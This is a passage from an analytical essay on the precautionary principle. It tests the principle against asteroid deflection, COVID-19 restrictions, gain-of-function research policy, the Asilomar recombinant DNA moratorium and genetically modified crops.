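Sunstein's critics accept that precautions can kill, but deny that this makes every precautionary principle incoherent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall says the objection assumes that any risk at all activates the principle, and that acting and not acting are about equally dangerous. But most versions of the principle require a severe danger, and in historical cases such as asbestos the dangers were usually unequal. Randall agrees that a precaution should not increase the overall threat. This concedes a good deal to Sunstein,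 because we can't know whether the overall threat has increased without comparing the dangers on both sides, including how likely they are.

Daniel Steel, one of the philosophers who proposed the lexical rule, turns the objection into a test he calls *consistency*: a precautionary rule must not forbid the remedy it recommends. A rule against anything that might conceivably cause a catastrophe forbids unlimited carbon emissions, but it also forbids cutting them, since Manson could describe how the cuts might lead to a depression and then to nuclear war. A rule that requires reasonably good evidence for a threat still forbids unlimited emissions but does not forbid the cuts.

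Steel also requires *proportionality*, meaning that a remedy should match how plausible and how serious the threat is. A proportionate remedy must be consistent, and it must also be efficient, meaning the least costly of the consistent remedies. Together these requirements prevent paralysis in many ordinary cases, because a modest remedy often could not plausibly cause a disaster as bad as the one it prevents.

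They also leave a lot to whoever sets the thresholds. If a rule applies to any plausible threat of a thousand deaths, it forbids both running the German reactors and replacing them with coal. If it applies only to sudden disasters on a national scale, closing the reactors passes the consistency test, because coal pollution kills gradually. If climate change counts as a disaster too, closing them may fail again. Steel's test can show that a rule contradicts itself, but a government can't use it to choose among several consistent rules.

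Taleb and his colleagues apply precaution only to risks of ruin, which excludes most of Sunstein's examples. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis would cover arsenic, new medicines and a modest number of nuclear power stations. The difficulty remains when both options threaten ruin.

### Are new dangers worse than old ones?

Another reply is to give more weight to a danger people would introduce than to one they already live with. Tomasik (2005), in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, shows why this can't be a general rule. Suppose a paper mill bleaches with chlorine, which produces dioxin, a potent carcinogen, and someone invents an equally cheap bleach with unknown by-products. If the mill assumed the worst about the new bleach, it would keep using chlorine, even though the new bleach's by-products would probably be less harmful than dioxin.

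Tomasik is much more cautious about unprecedented technologies. If such a technology works, people can enjoy it for billions of years, so a delay loses relatively little, while a mistake might do permanent damage. He presents this as expected-value reasoning, but notes that careful people who wait may leave the technology to less careful people.

An old danger has a record, which gives people a reason to prefer it to a new one, although Sunstein might see that preference as simple loss aversion. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years without dying out. By the rule of three, we can be about 95% confident that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only survivors can do the calculation. A technology that protects people only against natural extinction can therefore lower the risk by at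 most about 0.1 percentage points a century, and it is worth having only if its own risk is lower than that. A new technology has no record to show that its risk is so low. The argument helps little when the existing danger is itself recent, as in the choice between nuclear deterrence and disarmament.

### Asteroids and the rockets that could deflect them

A hypothetical case in which both options risk ruin shows how much these replies help. An asteroid might end civilisation. Rockets could deflect it, but someone could also use them to steer a harmless asteroid towards the Earth. The figures below are invented, and *m* is the unknown risk of misuse.

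| Option | Risk from natural impacts (chances in a million per century) | Risk from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Build telescopes now, and rockets only if an asteroid is coming | 2 | Close to 0 | About 2 |
| Build rockets now | 1 | *m* | 1 + *m* |

Suppose the rule is to avoid any plausible risk of ruin for which a safe remedy exists. Steel's test rules out building the rockets now, because they are also a plausible threat, but it allows the telescopes, which can't move an asteroid. The telescopes also cost less than a fleet of rockets. A government can therefore choose the telescopes without knowing *m*, unless it has reason to believe *m* is below about one in a million.

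Now suppose that telescopes would give too little warning to be useful, so the choice is between doing nothing and building rockets. Both options could lead to ruin, so confining precaution to ruin doesn't help us choose between them. Raising the standard of evidence would favour the rockets even if *m* were 1,000 in a million, because we know from craters that asteroids hit the Earth, while nobody has ever misused a deflection rocket. Preferring the familiar danger would favour doing nothing, even if *m* were close to zero. The right choice depends on whether *m* is above or below nine in a million, and only an estimate of the probabilities can help us judge that.

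Farber has proposed a rule for cases where nobody can supply such an estimate. Officials identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then choose a number α (alpha) between 0 and 1 for how pessimistic to be. The value of an option is

α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

When α is 1, the rule is maximin. Suppose a technology might bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 200, and a ban would be worth 0. The rule permits the technology if α is below one-third, which is also the break-even probability of disaster in an expected-value calculation. So α has the same role here as a probability, although it describes an attitude rather than the world. Farber likes that politicians and the public can understand the three questions involved, and that the rule considers lost benefits as well as disasters.

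The rule doesn't help with the asteroid, though. Whether or not the government builds rockets, the worst outcome is the end of civilisation and the best is that nothing happens. Under the rule, the options differ only in the price of the rockets, so doing nothing scores higher at every value of α.

### Futures worse than extinction

In the replies so far, extinction is the worst possible outcome. But Tomasik mentions that a technology might increase suffering indefinitely, and some philosophers believe that a future could contain so much suffering that extinction would be better. If such a future is plausible, the worst outcome of survival is worse than extinction, and maximin recommends extinction. Gardiner's version of maximin avoids this result because it applies only when people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Most people care a great deal about doing better than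 extinction, which would be the minimum here.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion without maximin. He uses a theory by Lara Buchak in which a risk-averse person gives extra weight to worse outcomes even when she knows the probabilities, much like the regulator who squared the probability of the better outcome. Pettigrew argues that someone who values the distant future and chooses this way may have reason not to reduce the risk of extinction.

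An invented example shows how this can happen. If humanity survives, there is a 5% chance of a vast and wonderful future worth 1,000, a 1% chance of a vast and terrible one worth −1,000, and a 94% chance of a modest future worth 1. Extinction is worth 0. To find the risk-weighted value, we start from the worst outcome and add each step up to a better one, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. With a 10% chance of extinction, this gives

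−1,000 + 0.991² × 1,000 + 0.891² × 1 + 0.045² × 999 ≈ −15.1

| Chance of extinction | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.8 | −15.1 |
| 5% | 38.9 | −15.8 |
| 0% | 40.9 | −16.4 |

Making extinction less likely raises the expected value but lowers the risk-weighted value. With no risk of extinction, squaring reduces the weight of the wonderful future from 5% to 0.25% and raises the weight of the terrible one from 1% to about 2%. The terrible future therefore counts about eight times as much as the wonderful one, although it is a fifth as likely.

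The result depends on the chance of the terrible future, for which there is no record. If that chance were 0.1%, and the modest future correspondingly more likely, removing a 10% risk of extinction would raise the risk-weighted value from about 1.0 to 1.5.

It also depends on letting possible futures with vast populations dominate the calculation. A government that uses Shulman and Thornley's method mostly counts the deaths of people now alive, and risk aversion then gives it more reason to prevent extinction. Many people also believe it would be wrong to cause, or even allow, the deaths of everyone alive for the sake of a better total.

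The example also assumes that preventing extinction makes good and bad futures more likely in the same proportion, which need not be true of a particular policy. Preventing a war might also make a permanent dictatorship less likely, and someone who fears terrible futures can work directly on preventing them. Survival also has option value, because people who are still alive can notice that things are going badly and change course. The option-value reply is weakest for the futures that Pettigrew's argument relies on most, since a permanent dictatorship might leave nobody able to change anything.

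Finally, one can reject the risk-averse rule itself. Buchak's theory allows people to be cautious about their own lives, but it is less clear that anyone should apply the same caution to humanity's whole future. An expected-value reasoner would still prefer survival in the example. She would prefer extinction only if she thought the terrible future was more likely than the wonderful one, or much worse than the wonderful one was good.

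## Does precaution fit pandemics and research on dangerous pathogens?

Governments have to decide how to respond to an outbreak and whether to allow experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Because governments can refuse only the experiments, an argument for precaution may work for one of these decisions and fail for the other.

### The call to cut travel in January 2020

On 26 January 2020, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) applied the argument about ruin to the new coronavirus in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*. China had already restricted travel for tens of millions of people, but many other countries had confirmed cases. The authors urged governments to reduce travel and contact immediately, while the virus was still poorly understood. They expected mass infection to overwhelm efforts to trace contacts and isolate individual patients.

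They argued that early figures make an outbreak look milder than it is. The average number of people each patient infects depends heavily on a few superspreaders, whom a small sample will probably miss. Deaths also come weeks after infections, so the first death rates are too low. Reducing contact works whatever the true figures are, and they considered it the only measure that does.

The point about death rates is only partly right, because doctors also miss many mild cases at the start of an outbreak, which makes the death rate look too high. But the recommendation requires only a serious chance that the virus is worse than it looks.

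The authors also claimed that governments must not use cost–benefit analysis here, because a failure to restrict travel "will eventually cost everything", if not in this outbreak then in a later one. This is the accumulation argument again, and it fails if people get better at controlling outbreaks fast enough. Citing a predator–prey model, they added that the world was close to a point at which extinction becomes certain, because fast travel favours increasingly deadly strains. Such a model can show how such a transition might happen, but it is weak evidence that humanity is near one.

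### Seventy-two epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected estimates of deaths in 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average toll was 4.9 million, far above the median of 76,000, because a few disasters such as the Black Death account for most of the deaths.

Fitting a fat tail to these figures causes a problem, because the standard formula puts no limit on the number of deaths, while a real pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive. The authors dealt with this by replacing each toll Y with

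Z = L − H log((H − Y) / (H − L))

where L is the smallest toll under consideration and H is the world's population, 7.7 billion. For tolls far below H, Z is almost the same as Y, but it goes to infinity as Y approaches H. They fitted the tail to Z, then converted the result back into deaths.

The fatness of the tail depends on a number ξ (xi), and if ξ is 1 or more, Z has an infinite average. They estimated ξ at 1.62. With that value, an epidemic whose death toll reaches some high threshold has about a one-in-four chance of killing at least ten times that many people. After converting back, they got an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data.

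Old death tolls are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis 10,000 times with each toll changed by up to 20%, and another 10,000 times with between one and seven epidemics left out. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1. But its standard error was 0.52, so values as low as 0.6 are compatible with the data. At 0.6, epidemics with ten times as many deaths would be about 46 times rarer, rather than four times rarer. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) shows that a log-normal distribution, which gives less probability to the most extreme events, fits the same data very closely.

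Either way, the average of past epidemics is a poor guide to the next one. Taleb (2020) concludes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that nobody should base decisions about pandemics on an average or a single forecast without a good reason to think that this outbreak is different. Cirillo and Taleb go further and say officials should never use standard epidemiological models for precaution. That seems too strong, because a list of death tolls can't show whether closing an airport would slow a virus. Finding out requires a model of how the virus spreads. The list also leaves out outbreaks that ended early, such as SARS and MERS, which each killed fewer than 1,000 people, so it overstates the danger of a typical new outbreak.

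### Should governments wait for better data?

The best-known objection to acting early came from the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis, in *A fiasco in the making?*, a March 2020 essay for the news site STAT. He complained that governments were taking drastic measures without reliable data. He called the World Health Organization's reported death rate of 3.4% meaningless because countries were mostly testing people who were already ill. As an illustration, he supposed that the coronavirus would infect 1% of Americans and kill 0.3% of those infected, or about 10,000 people. He also mentioned a scenario with 40 million deaths worldwide, without endorsing it.

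The United States recorded more than 10,000 deaths within three weeks, and eventually more than a million. Ioannidis was right that 3.4% was too high, but he was badly wrong to treat 1% as a reasonable guess at the share of people who would catch the virus. Later in 2020, he and two colleagues argued that pandemic forecasts had failed, partly because some had greatly overestimated the need for hospital beds. Taleb and two co-authors replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that single-number forecasts are the wrong tool for managing this kind of risk, so their failure is no reason to be less careful.

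Taleb explains in his book why the forecasts fail. The growth rate of an epidemic has a thin tail, but the number of deaths does not, because growth compounds. Suppose 1,000 people are infected and the epidemic grows unchecked for 60 days. There will be about a million infections if they double every six days, four million if they double every five days, and 33 million if they double every four days. These growth rates would be hard to tell apart in early data.

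Ioannidis made a better point about duration when he asked how long countries could keep up strict measures without serious harm to their economies and to people's mental health. The argument about fat tails doesn't address that question. Ignorance can justify restricting contact for a few weeks while the government tests a random sample of the population, but the government has a much weaker excuse for being ignorant after a year.

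### What the restrictions achieved

The effect of the restrictions on deaths is still disputed. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, estimated that measures in 11 countries had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May 2020. Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2023), in *Did Lockdowns Work?*, pooled studies that compared stricter places with less strict ones and estimated that the average lockdown in spring 2020 reduced Covid deaths by only about 3%.

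Part of the disagreement is about what people would have done without orders. The first estimate compares the actual epidemic with a hypothetical one in which nobody changed their behaviour. But frightened people stay at home even when not ordered to, so comparing places with strict and mild rules leaves out much of the benefit of reduced contact. It can still fairly measure what legal compulsion added.

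There is more evidence that timing mattered. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total. It also found that a mandatory lockdown might have been unnecessary if the government had introduced milder measures sooner.

Travel restrictions seem to have delayed the spread of COVID-19 but done little else. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) estimated that closing off Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days. It reduced cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February, but the virus had already spread. In their model, even a 90% cut in travel to and from China made only a modest difference unless people also reduced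 transmission within their communities. This supports the call by Norman and colleagues to reduce contact as well as travel.

Even short measures could do serious harm. Dutch primary schools closed for about eight weeks in 2020, in a country with excellent internet access. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021) reported in *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* that pupils lost about a fifth of a school year's learning, so on average they learned almost nothing at home. The losses were up to 60% larger for children whose parents had little education.

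Masks are among the cheapest precautions. In a footnote, Taleb and his co-authors claim that governments could have saved most of the trillions they spent if they had understood how protection multiplies when both people in a conversation wear a mask. If each mask blocked half the virus, two would block three-quarters. They also think that reducing the dose lowers the chance of infection more than proportionally. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that masks would have made the other measures unnecessary.

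### Why early measures are easier to defend

Suppose 1,000 people are infected, and infections double every three days without restrictions but halve every two weeks with them. A government that waits 12 days will have 16,000 infections and need eight weeks of restrictions to get back to 1,000. Waiting for better data may therefore lead to more restriction as well as more deaths.

Break-even analysis gives the same answer. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Two weeks of early restrictions, at an assumed cost of $20 billion, would be worthwhile if they reduced the chance of such a pandemic by 1 in 800. A year of restrictions costing $2 trillion would have to reduce the chance, or the damage, by an eighth.

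Most alarms will be false, so officials have to count the cost of responding to those too. With 50 false or minor alarms for every real pandemic, the two-week measures would cost about $1 trillion per pandemic. They would still pay for themselves if they stopped one pandemic in 16, though nobody knows whether they would stop that many. The case for them is weaker if they only postpone a pandemic.

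A short measure also has option value, because a government can lift it when better information arrives. For this to work, the measure must expire on a set date unless officials justify renewing it. At the start, the burden of proof can reasonably fall on people who want to wait, since a delay cannot be undone. After a few months, it should fall on people who want to keep the measure, because by then they can measure the harm from both the disease and the restrictions.

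### Making bird flu contagious

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal, the ferret. H5N1 kills many of the people it infects but does not spread reliably between people. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that Yoshihiro Kawaoka reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment, and that the US government had funded the work. The government's biosecurity advisers recommended against publishing the papers, and researchers declared a moratorium on such experiments. Both papers were still published in 2012.

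Experiments like these are called *gain-of-function* research because they give a pathogen new abilities. The most worrying ones could create a *potential pandemic pathogen*. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) defines this as a pathogen that may be highly contagious and highly deadly and is not already present in humans.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

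In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby estimated how many people such work might kill. They used records of infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, and allowed for the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic. *Gain-of-Function Research*, which reviews the debate, gives their result as a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. They thought such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. But the lowest probability multiplied by the lowest toll is 200 deaths, so the published minimum seems to combine the lowest toll with the highest probability.

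Fouchier started from the same data and concluded that a pandemic would occur once in 33 billion years. His estimate of the risk is far lower than any other in the table.

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of causing a pandemic, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, level-3 records | One laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, data from a US research institute | One laboratory worker | 0.05% to 0.6% |
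| Fouchier | H5N1 work under his precautions | About 0.000000003% |
| Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy | Accidents in all such research in the United States | 0.002% to 0.1% |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Accidents and misuse worldwide | 0.016% to 0.8% |

The last row comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which doubles Gryphon's figures to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies them by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. If that risk stayed constant, it would add up to between 1.6% and 55% over a century. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other, since the risk from one worker can't exceed the risk from the whole laboratory.

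Fouchier replies that average laboratories are a poor guide to the risk at his, which takes special precautions. Good precautions surely reduce the risk, but his figure is more than three million times smaller than the lowest estimate for an ordinary laboratory. A reduction that large requires multiplying the effects of many safeguards and assuming that they fail independently, but one mistake can defeat several at once. In 2014, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shipped a sample of a mild flu virus without knowing that H5N1 had contaminated it, so people handling the sample had no reason to take the precautions designed for H5N1.

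The formula from *Probing the Improbable* shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's reasoning is unsound, and that the risk is 0.01% a year if it is. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in a million a year, about 33,000 times his figure.

The record of accidents doesn't settle the dispute. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that US laboratories notified the authorities of 639 possible releases of regulated pathogens and toxins between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, and none of these infections was fatal or spread to anyone else. But even if each infection had a 20% chance of spreading, there would be a 9% chance that none of the 11 would spread. Many regulated agents, such as anthrax, hardly spread between people, so these cases are even weaker evidence about a virus engineered to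 be contagious.

### What the experiments might be good for

Supporters of this research say it can show which mutations would make an animal virus dangerous. Health officials could then look for those mutations on farms and in markets, and manufacturers could prepare vaccines against the most likely strains. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural bird flu, though not together in one strain, so bird flu might have been evolving in that direction anyway.

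The benefit depends on a natural virus acquiring the same mutations, someone sampling it in time, and governments responding. *A Plea for Caution* describes the modified flu as having limited benefits that depend on an unlikely event, while a much more likely event could cause enormous harm. It recommends restricting such work to a few laboratories with the highest level of containment.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, propose a stricter test based on the Nuremberg Code, the rules drawn up after the Second World War for experiments on people. An experiment's humanitarian benefits must be large enough to offset its risk to human life, and scientists must have no safer way to obtain them. The second condition matters most. Someone who wants to know how flu adapts to humans can compare the genes of existing strains,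 or study a single viral protein that can't infect anybody. A dangerous experiment should be credited only with what it adds to such work.

An expected-value reasoner would agree. If each laboratory-year carried a 0.01% risk of a pandemic that killed 2 million people, ten laboratories working for ten years would cause 20,000 expected deaths. To justify that, their research would have to save over 20,000 more lives than safer research would. Under Fouchier's estimate of the risk, the same programme would cause fewer than five expected deaths even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, so a small benefit could justify it.

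When the estimates differ this much, the policy depends on who has the burden of proof. I think the scientists who want to do the experiment should have it. They know the most about their own safeguards, they can often choose a safer method, and the people who would die in a pandemic have not agreed to the risk. A regulator still has to state what evidence of safety would be enough.

### From a funding pause to a ban

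US policy has moved towards the strong precautionary principle, with some reversals. In October 2014, after the contaminated shipment and other accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause in December 2017 but required an extra review for risky grants, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). In 2024 the government announced a broader system of review, but President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. Two days after his order, NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to its *Implementation Update*, and prepared to suspend existing projects.

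The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the ban and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

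Research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead after review. The scientist and her institution must assess its risks and benefits and explain how they will prevent a dangerous result. A single independent body then advises the funding agency. Anyone who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy also contains a plausibility threshold. It counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it possible but highly unlikely. This rules out fanciful fears, but the same wording applies to a local outbreak and a worldwide pandemic. The threshold for harm is low, since a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system is enough to meet it, and that is very far from ruin.

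That may be why the policy affects research with little chance of causing a pandemic. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, about half of the 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter regulation, thinks the rules could be too lax or too strict in practice. The biosafety expert Gigi Gronvall expects them to discourage infectious disease research in general. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), specialists warn that the ban could leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks.

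Some of the uncertainty comes from an instruction in a footnote for officials to weigh the harm against a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines. Deciding what the ban covers therefore requires a cost–benefit judgement, and a scientist can't always know beforehand whether her experiment is forbidden. The five-year penalty for misjudging it gives her a strong reason to study something else.

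NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives funding agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance on the details, although another passage allows them two months longer. The flagged projects stay on hold until the guidance and the review body are in place. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposed new safety rules covering all biohazards, with fewer requirements for low-risk work.

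The ban applies only to federal money, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. The government also has little control over laboratories abroad. If a quarter of the world's dangerous research happens in the United States, ending all the US work would leave three-quarters of the risk, assuming none of that work moved abroad.

### Could a pandemic cause extinction?

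The worst pandemics in Cirillo and Taleb's data were global catastrophes. By their estimates, the Black Death killed about 35% of the world's population and the Plague of Justinian about 29%, and humanity recovered from both. They warn of a "potentially existential risk", but their formula allows for everyone dying only because they set its upper limit at the whole population. The data can't show whether a disease could kill the last survivors.

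There are biological reasons to doubt that a natural pandemic could cause human extinction. A pathogen that kills quickly has less time to spread, some people are usually resistant, and isolated communities may escape infection. Someone might design a pathogen to avoid some of these limits, and advances in AI may make this easier. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports estimates from a 2008 conference in Oxford that reflect this difference. Participants put the chance of a natural pandemic killing more than a billion people by 2100 at 5%, and the chance of one causing extinction at 0.05%, a hundred times lower. For engineered pandemics the figures were 10% and 2%, so extinction was only five times less likely. These were informal guesses, and later forecasters gave engineered pandemics a much lower chance of causing extinction.

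The argument about ruin therefore fits outbreak response poorly. Extinction is very unlikely, the danger exists whatever the government does, and long restrictions are themselves harmful. The case for acting early depends on exponential growth and the small initial burden of acting, and an expected-value calculation can include both.

Dangerous experiments are closer to what Taleb and colleagues had in mind, because they are repeated and avoidable, and one escaped pathogen could spread worldwide. But most escapes would end far short of ruin, and the most likely disaster is a pandemic from which humanity would recover. The risk of such a pandemic justifies demanding strong evidence of safety for the few experiments that could start one, but not treating tuberculosis research the same way.

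## Does precaution fit genetically engineered organisms?

In 1974 biologists halted some of their own experiments because nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were. They had recently learned to cut DNA at chosen points and join pieces from different species, making *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

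In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would have made bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or able to make toxins, in ways their strains were not already. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA from other viruses or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The moratorium lasted just over seven months, until a conference of about 150 molecular biologists at Asilomar, California, ended on 27 February 1975.

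### From a halt to containment

*Trust in Science* describes a circular problem that the conference faced. Scientists could find out how dangerous the experiments were only by doing some of them, and the moratorium was meant to prevent that risk. They responded by matching the containment to the estimated danger. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out four levels of containment in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

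| Level | Type of experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and probably slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that should be no more harmful than the originals | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates droplets |
| Moderate | Might produce an organism that causes disease or disrupts ecosystems | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
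| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria that grow only in the laboratory |

The weakened bacteria were a form of *biological containment*, which the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner championed at the meeting. If a microbe can't survive outside the lab, a careless worker who lets it out does much less harm. Berg and colleagues expected this to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They still deferred a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

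Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped call for the moratorium. A committee of the National Institutes of Health adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and the restrictions stayed largely unchanged until the end of 1978.

Berg (2004), in an anniversary essay also called *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, accepted that the scientists who had seen no danger were right. By then, researchers had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. By the rule of three, 300 million harmless experiments would suggest that the average chance of such a hazard is below about 1 in 100 million per experiment. This record is weaker evidence about the most worrying experiments, because scientists did those under strict containment or not at all.

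The pause was still reasonable given what people knew in 1974. It delayed a few kinds of research by some months, and scientists used the time to design safer methods. The argument from option value is most convincing in cases like this, where waiting did little harm and people learned a lot from it.

### The case against modified crops

Containment doesn't help with crops, because farmers have to grow them outdoors. Taleb and colleagues therefore apply their ruin principle to them. They argue that modified plants can cross with wild ones, after which nobody can separate the two, so a mistake may be permanent. Almost everyone is also exposed through food. By 2014 about 90% of US maize and 94% of US soybeans were genetically modified, and maize is an ingredient in many processed foods.

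They also worry about monoculture, the planting of a single crop over large areas. If the plants are nearly identical, one disease can ruin the crop, as blight did to Ireland's potatoes in the 1840s.

Their most distinctive argument is that selection limits the harm from traditional breeding more than the harm from genetic engineering. Breeders make gradual changes, and a harmful variety usually dies out locally before it spreads. A genetic engineer can move a gene from a fish into a tomato, and farmers can plant the result widely before it has been tested over many generations in different places. They therefore describe the risks of breeding as thin-tailed and those of engineering as fat-tailed.

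*Response to review by Trevor Charles* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) answers eleven objections from Charles, a microbiologist. He asked how a crop could cause global harm. He also pointed out that farmers planted monocultures long before genetic engineering, and that people, not nature, have always selected crops.

They reply that they don't need to identify a mechanism, because their argument about cascades applies to any system with connected parts, and planting modified crops around the world connects ecosystems that used to be separate. They agree that monoculture is a danger in its own right. They don't object to selection by people, as long as the changes are small and well tested.

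Some of the evidence Taleb and colleagues cite counts against their argument. In 2004 the US National Academy of Sciences ranked ways of changing plants by how likely they were to have unintended genetic effects. The most likely was mutation breeding, an older technique in which breeders expose plants to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants. One method of inserting a gene from a close relative ranked as less likely to have such effects than cross-pollination between closely related species. Taleb and colleagues answer that the order might be different for effects on ecosystems, and that genetic engineering takes the three places just below mutation breeding. Even so, the ranking suggests that the particular change matters more than whether genetic engineering produced it.

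### Is there a route from one crop to global ruin?

The Parrott Lab, a plant-breeding group at the University of Georgia, takes the feared disaster to be one in which a modified crop displaces the world's other crops and a new disease then destroys it. The group thinks this could not happen, for several reasons:

- No variety grows everywhere. Plants have to suit the local temperature, soil and length of day, which takes far more genes than anyone has seen move between plants.
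- Few plant diseases, if any, thrive in every climate.
- Farmers can use chemicals to protect a crop while breeders develop resistant varieties.
- A conventionally bred plant could cause the same disaster just as easily.

The United States had a small version of this disaster in 1970. Most of its maize shared a trait that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce but also made the plants vulnerable to a fungus, which destroyed about 15% of the national crop. Seed companies soon replaced the trait. Taleb and his co-authors are right that uniform crops fail together, but breeders had introduced this trait without genetic engineering, and the loss was very far from ruin.

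Any new crop variety, including one made by mutation breeding, might lead to disaster by a route nobody has thought of. If supporters of a ban on genetically engineered crops think an unknown route is reason enough, they would have to ban much of conventional breeding too. Otherwise, they need to describe a route that biologists find plausible. A limit on how much farmland may grow a single variety would address the danger of monoculture without this problem, and it would apply however the variety was made.

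### What the crops have done so far

*Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reviewed about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. Patterns of disease in North America, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, had not diverged from those in western Europe, where people had eaten little of it. The report also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had directly damaged the environment, although weeds that survive herbicides had become a major problem for farmers.

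The effect on yields depends on what researchers compare. Charles cited a 2014 analysis by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, who pooled 147 studies and estimated that genetically modified crops increased yields by 22% and reduced pesticide use by 37% on average. The gains were largest for insect-resistant crops and in developing countries. The National Academies found no sign in national data for the United States that genetic engineering had made yields grow faster. Both findings may be correct, because insect resistance helps most where insects destroy much of the harvest.

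Taleb and colleagues reply to Charles that total pesticide use is the wrong measure. Some modified plants make their own insecticide, which people eat, and others let farmers spray weedkiller directly on the crop. This is a good reason to test food for residues, but it is an ordinary health question that cost–benefit analysis can deal with.

Two or three decades without a disaster can't rule out a very rare one, which is the point of the comparison with Russian roulette. But the evidence shows that refusing genetically engineered crops means giving up benefits.

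### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes for making beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In a 2014 paper, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in approving the rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India over the previous decade, counting disability such as blindness as well as death.

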